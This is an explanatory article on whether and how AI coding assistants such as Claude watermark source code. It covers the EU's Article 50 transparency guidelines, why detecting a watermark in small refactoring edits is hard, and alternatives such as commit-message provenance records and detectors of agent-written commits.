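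The European Commission (2026) published a draft of those guidelines in May. The draft listed "Source code" among the outputs that Article 50(2) does not cover, but it did not define the term or mention code comments. The law firm William Fry interpreted the exclusion as treating source code as a technical output.

The European Commission published the final version, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), on 20 July. Point 68 defines source code as content in a programming, scripting, markup, query or configuration language that a computer is meant to interpret, compile or execute. The exclusion "may also include" comments in ordinary language that are an integral part of the code. The Commission also names database queries, software libraries and configuration files in JSON and YAML.

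Its reasoning, in point 67, starts from the purpose of Article 50(2), which is to protect people from deception and manipulation by helping them distinguish AI-generated content from other content. The rule doesn't target content that is unrelated to this purpose and that people can't perceive or aren't meant to interpret, verify or act on. In the May draft, the Commission also justified excluding some outputs by their very low risk of misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception, but it dropped this reason from the final section on exclusions.

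This reasoning suits most source code less well than it suits a configuration file that only a server reads, because developers interpret and verify each other's code every day. Source code also meets the Commission's definition of text as a sequence of characters or numbers that people can read and understand. The low risk of deception seems the better argument, since a sorting function is unlikely to mislead voters or impersonate anyone. Teachers and security reviewers have good reasons to want code marked, but Article 50 mainly addresses other problems.

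Because the Commission doesn't base the exclusion on the difficulty of marking code, better watermarks could lower the 200-token threshold for prose without bringing source code into scope. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law. If the court decided that source code counts as text, providers could still rely on Article 50(2), which requires reliable marking only as far as technically feasible and allows for the limitations of different types of content.

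### Where the exclusion ends

A coding assistant produces more than source code. If Claude returns a function followed by a long explanation, the function is outside the rule and the explanation is probably inside it. The short description at the top of `mean_above` is clearly part of the code. It is less clear whether a ten-page manual in a comment at the top of a file counts as code, since the program would work just as well if the manual were in a separate document.

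A literal reading of point 68 could exempt a news article if the AI delivers it as a finished web page, because the page is written in HTML, a markup language. This would defeat the purpose of the rule, and a regulator would probably treat the article as text and only the surrounding tags as code.

For coding agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, the Commission excludes intermediate reasoning and actions, such as web requests, that people aren't meant to see directly. The agent's final written report to the user would normally count as text. Internal technical documentation can also be exempt, but only if a limited group of professionals uses it and the company has safeguards against outside use.

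A separate exception covers standard editing and minor alterations, and the Commission's examples include formatting and translation. Yet Anthropic says that Claude's translations carry a watermark, because Claude chooses every word. So Anthropic marks translations as well as source code without a clear legal need.

### Why a provider might mark code anyway

Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region. It doesn't explain why it marks code, but there are several plausible reasons.

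The simplest reason is that a single model writes both prose and code, often in the same answer. To exempt code, the software would have to switch the watermark off when code begins and on again when it ends. This is fairly easy when the model writes to a file whose name ends in `.py`. It's harder when an explanation contains half a line of code, or when a customer requests JSON through the API and the JSON contains a long product description. The detector would also need to find the same boundaries. Otherwise it would count the unmarked code too, and the extra tokens would weaken the score.

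Companies also had little time to prepare. The final guidelines came out 13 days before the law took effect, and in December the drafters of the code of practice were still asking how to mark software. The guidelines' May draft gave companies some warning, but it was only for consultation. A provider that marked everything didn't have to guess which outputs the Commission would require it to mark, or how a court might later change that requirement.

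If Anthropic is right about the effect on code, an exemption would also bring its customers little benefit. Marking code could help a university, for example, because a long program written from scratch may have enough free choices to reveal Claude's involvement, and its comments would add to the signal. But a provider that exempted code would satisfy the guidelines just as well, and developers would have one less possible source of variation to worry about.

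### How developers reacted

Many developers disliked the watermark. Within days, some had released tools to remove it, and one passed 14,000 stars on GitHub (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*). GitHub users star projects they like or want to follow, so the count is a sign of strong interest but doesn't measure how many people used the tool. TechRadar quoted one critic's prediction in its headline, *'I think that Claude is about to start hemorrhaging customers'*.

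Anthropic's announcement answers several of the questions that users had sent in:

- **Privacy:** the watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, an organisation or a conversation. Sakáč, in *Watermarking u Claude Code je tu*, also told Czech developers this when reporting that the mark had reached Claude Code.
- **Hidden characters:** there are none, so the watermark can't leave invisible symbols in a source file that confuse a compiler.
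- **Cost and speed:** the watermark adds no tokens, so the price stays the same, and the effect on speed is negligible.
- **Ownership:** it doesn't change who owns the output or who is legally responsible for it.

These answers are convincing, though limited. Removing the watermark would require changing the text, and Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite would succeed while light editing probably wouldn't. A tool that only strips invisible characters would leave the watermark in place. One that renames variables and rewords comments might remove it, but could also break the program, which is what worries many developers about watermarks. Most users of such a tool couldn't check whether it had worked, because they don't have access to the detector.

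The March draft of the code of practice would have had signatories prohibit, in their terms of use or documentation, the intentional removal of marks, except to test a watermark's security. Running a formatter or renaming a variable for clarity wouldn't normally count as intentional removal, even if it removed the mark.

Anthropic's reply is less convincing to developers who want identical output each time, or who want to choose whether their code carries a watermark. It describes no setting for turning the watermark off. On the six older models with the warning, changing the temperature may weaken the watermark, but this also changes how the model writes.

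### Other providers and outside measurements

Anthropic says that other major developers have signed the same code of practice and will add their own watermarks. TechRadar expected the European rules to push OpenAI and Google to follow. Google's DeepMind laboratory has already developed a watermark, SynthID-Text, and tested it on Gemini users.

Signing the code of practice doesn't commit a company to marking source code, because signatories' duties extend only as far as Article 50(2). A company can comply fully whether its assistant marks every program it writes or none, so customers of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Mistral can't infer from European law whether those companies' assistants mark their code. Each provider also has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise another company's watermark.

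For now, someone who wants to check a file may have to consult several detectors. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for example through a shared service or a standard way of forwarding requests. PPC Land reports that the code lets them restrict text detectors to verified experts because text watermarks are less reliable than other kinds. But in its guidelines, the Commission expects detection to be available to anyone who might come across the content.

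In *Watermarks Without Verification*, distortion-free SynthID-Text marks were barely detectable in short programs. Results for Claude may differ because it is a different model, Anthropic may use different settings, and real projects contain much longer files.

Independent researchers with access to Anthropic's detector could measure how often it recognises Claude's code, and how often it wrongly flags code that people wrote before Claude existed. Measuring how the watermark affects the code itself is harder, because it requires marked and unmarked output from the same model. Anthropic added watermarks to some older models long after their release, so a researcher with stored solutions from before the change could run the same problems again and compare the results.

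The researcher would need about 15,000 independent solutions from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the pass rate from 90% to 89% at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic might also have changed something else about the service in the meantime, which could affect the results more than the watermark does.

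## Refactoring and other work that needs exact, predictable output

A developer who asks a coding assistant to refactor code (restructure it without changing what it does), fix a single comparison, or update one line of a configuration file usually wants only that change. Nearly every token in the output is either copied from existing code or dictated by the request, which leaves few token choices for a watermark to alter.

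### Free tokens in three refactoring tasks

Suppose a developer asks an assistant to rename `count` to `matches` in the `mean_above` function. There is only one correct result, because the request supplies the new name and the assistant has to copy everything else. This leaves no room for a watermark in the function, although the assistant's message to the developer could carry one.

The model has slightly more freedom if the developer asks it to move the loop into a separate function and lets it choose the name:

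```python
def sum_and_count(values, limit):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for v in values:
        if v > limit:
            total += v
            count += 1
    return total, count

def mean_above(values, limit):
    """Return the mean of the values above limit."""
    total, count = sum_and_count(values, limit)
    return total / count
```

Here the model chose the new function's name, the order of the two returned values, and whether the new function goes above or below the old one. If the name takes three tokens and the other two choices take one each, the model had a free choice in five of about 90 tokens.

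If the developer instead asks for a free rewrite of a 300-line module, the model can choose new local names, comments, helper functions and algorithms. The table shows the earlier green-list calculation for all three tasks, under the optimistic assumption that every free token is green.

| Task | Tokens | Free tokens | Free tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a variable to a given name | 60 | 0 | 31 |
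| Extract a function and name it | 90 | 5 | 38 |
| Rewrite a module freely | 3,000 | Probably hundreds | 219 |

Only the free rewrite is likely to carry a detectable watermark. If each free token were an even choice between two options, detecting a watermark with a bias of 2 would require about 575 of them, or 19% of the module. That seems possible for a real rewrite, but less so if the developer tells the model to keep the existing structure and style.

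A better detector wouldn't help much with the extracted function. *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that the strength of a distortion-free watermark can't exceed the entropy of the model's choices. At best, each bit of entropy halves the probability that unmarked code would match the key equally well. Getting that probability down to 3 in 100,000 takes 15 bits, but five free tokens with one bit each provide only five.

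Anthropic makes a similar point about proofreading. If Claude corrects only grammar and punctuation, the watermark can exist only in the corrections, which may be too few for it to be detected. Models also tend to keep existing names when they have the choice, as Fahad and colleagues found when they gave models full source code while developing PromptMark. The mark was even harder to detect in that setup than in a simpler version, in which 39% of marked programs were detected at a 1% false positive rate.

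A positive result on a refactored file can also be misleading. If Claude wrote the original module and a person later renamed a few variables by hand, most of the watermark may remain. The test would then detect Claude's earlier work but couldn't identify who did the refactoring.

### A watermark on repository-level work

In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang and colleagues tested the green-list watermark on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues in open-source Python projects. A coding agent running on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model attempted the tasks without a watermark, then with the watermark at 15 settings. The detector examined only the lines that the agent added.

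The agent solved 44% of the tasks without a watermark. At the two settings where the watermark was easiest to detect, with AUROCs of 0.750 and 0.774, it solved 26% and 16%. Seven settings kept more than 80% of the original solve rate, but their AUROCs ranged from 0.518 to 0.682. In the same paper, a green-list setting tested with a different model on short standalone problems reached an AUROC of 0.97 and kept 84% of the unmarked performance.

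Fifty tasks is a small sample, and the drop from 44% to 26% means only nine fewer solved tasks. If the bias applied to everything the agent wrote, some failures may also have come from damaged commands rather than damaged code. Still, the result agrees with the token counts above. A patch to an existing project contains few free choices, so a detectable watermark needs a bias strong enough to do real harm.

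The experiment didn't cover distortion-free watermarks. No one appears to have published measurements of how many unrequested lines a watermark adds to an edit, or how often it makes an edit fail. The comparisons below are therefore based on how the schemes work.

### Diffs, names and exact quotations

Developers review a change as a diff, a list of the lines it adds and removes. Renaming `count` in `mean_above` changes three lines. If a rewriting watermark also changed `total` to `result` and `v > limit` to `limit < v`, the diff would grow to six lines, and the reviewer would have to check three that nobody asked for. The software could avoid this by altering only what the model had changed, but that would leave nothing to alter, because the developer chose the new name.

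Watermarks that act on token choices can also add unneeded lines if the model outputs the whole file again. If the model has a 0.01% chance of miscopying each of 2,000 tokens, the chance of at least one unwanted change is 18% without a watermark. A green-list bias of 2 raises it to 38%, while a distortion-free watermark leaves it at 18% on average. A low temperature makes these copying errors very rare in all three cases.

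Many coding agents avoid copying whole files by using an edit format in which the model quotes the old text exactly and then gives its replacement. Software searches the file for the quotation and rejects the edit if even one space is different. With the same 0.01% risk per token, a 50-token quotation fails 0.5% of the time without a watermark and 1.2% of the time with the green list. The agent can usually notice the failure and try again, so the main effect is delay.

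Rewriting watermarks can also break an agent's later edits. If separate software changes `total` to `result` after the model has written a file, the model's next edit may quote a line containing `total` that no longer exists. To avoid this, the agent would have to reread the file after every marked edit, or the software would have to wait until the agent had finished.

| What the developer wants | Biased watermark | Distortion-free watermark | Rewriting watermark |
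|---|---|---|---|
| No unneeded lines in the diff | Slightly more slips | No more slips on average | Adds lines unless limited to new code |
| Names that follow house rules | Can favour a name that breaks them | Follows them as often as the unmarked model | Breaks them unless the software knows them |
| Unchanged public interfaces | Slightly more slips | No more slips on average | Safe only if it leaves public names alone |
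| Exact quotations in edits | Slightly more failures | No more failures on average | Can make later quotations fail |
| The same answer twice | Possible at temperature zero, but it may differ from the unmarked answer | Possible at temperature zero, with no mark | Possible if the software makes the same choices each time |

A project's naming conventions matter most in the extraction task. If the model would otherwise follow the project's naming style 85% of the time and another style 15% of the time, the green list raises the chance of the wrong style to 22% on average. Automatic style checkers catch some of these cases, such as `NumVal` in a Python project, but they miss others, such as `get` where the team always writes `fetch`.

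### Temperature zero and repeatable answers

Developers often want the same request to give the same answer, for example when they are debugging an automated process. They usually set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most likely token. A hosted model can still give different answers, because small rounding differences between runs can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

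At temperature zero, a distortion-free watermark has no randomness to replace, so the developer gets exactly the same code as without it. Low temperatures have nearly the same effect. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of SynthID-Text on short programs, detection averaged an AUROC of 0.56 at a temperature of 0.25 and 0.91 at 1.25. The watermark itself lowered pass@1 by only about 0.1 percentage points on average, but higher temperatures made the code worse.

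The green list still leaves a mark, but it can reverse close choices. Suppose the model gives `>` a 60% chance and `>=` 40%. An unmarked model at temperature zero always writes `>`. If the key makes `>` red and `>=` green, a bias of 2 makes the model always write `>=` instead, even if `>` is correct. This happens with a quarter of keys when half the vocabulary is green.

*SynMark* prevents some of these reversals by reducing the bias at keywords, operators and whitespace. But the reduced bias protects the top choice only if it is at least 7.4 times as likely as the most likely alternative that the watermark favours. In the example above, `>` is only 1.5 times as likely as `>=`, so the reduced bias would not protect it.

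At higher temperatures, watermarking with a fixed key makes repeated answers more alike. He, Li and colleagues prove that a distortion-free watermark reaches its maximum strength only when the key fully determines each token. If an answer contains 20 choices between two equally likely names, two unmarked runs would agree on all 20 about once in a million attempts. Two runs watermarked with the same key and 30 rounds of the SynthID-Text tournament would agree on all 20 at least 10% of the time, if the watermark applied to every choice.

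Some developers would welcome a watermark that makes a model give the same answer to the same prompt, but they can't rely on it because the provider can change the watermark key at any time.

### Speed and speculative decoding

Computing a few keyed numbers for each token takes very little time compared with running a large model. More elaborate schemes, such as the one by Yu and colleagues that checks the language's grammar, take longer. A rewriting watermark adds a delay after the model finishes. Phan and colleagues recommend that researchers report the slowest responses as well as the average, since a coding assistant that occasionally stalls is annoying even if it is usually fast.

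The less obvious drawback involves speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once. The software accepts a proposed token with probability min(1, P/Q), where P is the probability the large model gives it and Q is the probability the draft model gave it. After a rejection, the software draws a replacement so that the output keeps the large model's probabilities. Accepting more proposals saves more time.

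A watermark can slow speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and a large model checks them. Suppose both models assign `total` and `result` equal probability. Without a watermark, the software accepts every proposal. If a watermark key determines the large model's token but the draft model ignores the key, the two models choose the same token only half the time. Giving both models the same key helps, but they still disagree more often than necessary whenever their probabilities differ. Hu and Huang proved in 2024 that no scheme can always preserve both full watermark strength, as they defined it, and full speed.

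He, Li and colleagues found a way around this result. Speculative decoding normally uses a random number to decide whether to accept each proposed token, and their method generates that number from the key as well. The final token then depends entirely on keyed numbers, which the detector can recompute. They prove that this gives the maximum watermark strength without lowering the acceptance rate.

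In refactoring, the watermark should slow generation only slightly, even without this method. When copying existing code, both models usually give almost all the probability to the same next token, so their choices match with or without a watermark. But neither Anthropic nor the studies described here report separate speed measurements for code editing.

### Exempting code, marking comments or adding a switch

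European law doesn't require providers to mark source code, so they can accommodate developers who need exact output in several ways. The simplest is to exempt all code from watermarking, but universities and security teams would then lose a useful signal in long programs written from scratch. Exempting only edits to existing files would lose much less, because small edits rarely carry a detectable watermark anyway.

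A provider could also watermark only the comments. This protects the program's behaviour almost completely, provided the watermarking software skips comments that other tools read as instructions. It would work for a heavily documented module, but a one-line comment is far too short to carry a detectable watermark, and renaming a variable may not involve any comments. Anyone who wanted to hide the code's origin could also delete the comments in seconds.

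Letting users turn the watermark off would suit developers best, since they know which tasks need exact output. A company or university could lock the setting for its own accounts, but a student who planned to submit Claude's work would use a personal account and switch the watermark off. Compulsory marking has a weaker form of the same problem because, as Phan and colleagues point out, users can move to a competitor that doesn't mark its output. The provider then loses customers, while most of the benefit of marking goes to other people.

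### Provenance records

The remaining option is a provenance record, a statement of the code's origin kept alongside it. The record doesn't depend on the model having a choice of tokens, so it works as well for a renamed variable as for a new module.

Some developers already write such statements in code comments. *On Developers' Self-Declaration of AI-Generated Code* (Kashif, Liang and Tahir, 2025) collected 613 examples from 586 GitHub repositories. About 35% simply stated that AI had written the code, nearly always naming the tool. Others explained what the code did, gave the prompt or the date, or commented on its quality. One developer described a class as 75% human and 25% AI. About 69% of the comments applied to a particular piece of code, such as a function, and the rest to a whole file.

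The researchers also surveyed 111 practitioners, of whom 13.5% said they always declared AI-generated code, 63.1% said they sometimes did and 23.4% said they never did. The most common reason for declaring it was to keep track of code that might need checking later. Common reasons for not declaring it were that they had changed the code so much that it had become their own, or that they thought a declaration was unnecessary. One respondent compared declaring AI-generated code to declaring the use of a spell-checker. More than a third of the respondents were in Pakistan, so the percentages may not apply to developers elsewhere.

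Comments are a poor fit for refactoring because they add lines to the diff. A note in the commit message avoids this, and many coding agents can write one automatically. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes three forms: a "Co-authored-by" line naming the agent, an extra line such as "Generated by: Claude", and, less often, an account that names the agent as the commit's author.

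Claude Code adds a co-author line to every commit by default, according to Velazquez (2026) in *You can disable AI attribution in Claude Code commits*. According to the website VelvetShark, one setting removes this line and a similar one in pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project). OpenAI's Codex has a comparable setting. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution*, shows how a team can store it with the project so that everyone's commits carry the same line, or leave it blank for exploratory work. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases.

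Open-source projects increasingly ask for records of this kind. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, studied 281 AI policies, mostly from popular projects. They found that 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions and 48.8% required contributors to disclose its use, usually in the pull request or commit message. There is no common format. Some projects require an "Assisted-by" line, while others forbid the "Co-authored-by" line that some agents add by default.

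A written record can also express things that a watermark can't. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes a project that asks contributors to say whether their work is fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated or mostly human-written. But it is unclear how often contributors follow such rules. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025), a study of 14,300 commits, found that developers often mentioned AI tools but rarely stated that AI had written part of the code. Fear of a hostile reaction may be one reason, though the study found no sign of a backlash and only slightly more scrutiny of commits that credited AI.

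Provenance records are most useful to reviewers and maintainers, because they show which tool was involved without any risk to the code. They are less useful to someone who finds a function copied into another project without its logs and commit messages. *SynMark* argues for watermarks on these grounds, because a watermark can be copied along with the code.

*TrajMark* (2026) proposes marking the log of an agent's steps instead of the final patch, an approach between keeping a record and watermarking the code. The log may include searches, failed attempts and tests, so the watermark can use choices that don't appear in the patch. A company could use the mark to check whose agent did the work, but only if somebody has kept the log.

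### When the author does not cooperate

Provenance records depend on honesty, because a developer can delete the co-author line, and a student may have good reason to. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well software can recognise an agent's work without its signatures. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub repositories, including work by Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules, then removed the signatures and trained detectors on the commit messages and code changes.

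The best detector had an AUROC of 0.859. But agents had signed only 5.9% of the commits, and at that share, at most 33.2% of the flagged commits were counted as agent-written. The true figure could be somewhat higher, because the researchers had to count unsigned agent commits as human. Even so, a project that rejected every flagged commit would probably lose a lot of human work.

Most of the signal came from long commit messages and large changes. In the typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human ones. The AUROC was 0.716 from the code change alone, and detection was much harder among commits of similar size. A small refactoring with a short, hand-written message is therefore among the hardest to detect.

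Horikawa and colleagues conclude that detectors can help reviewers decide which commits to check first, but can't replace a record made at the time. A watermark would also be of little help to an investigator with a disputed ten-line refactoring and no such record. The most useful evidence would probably be the assistant's logs, if the developer's employer or the provider had kept them.
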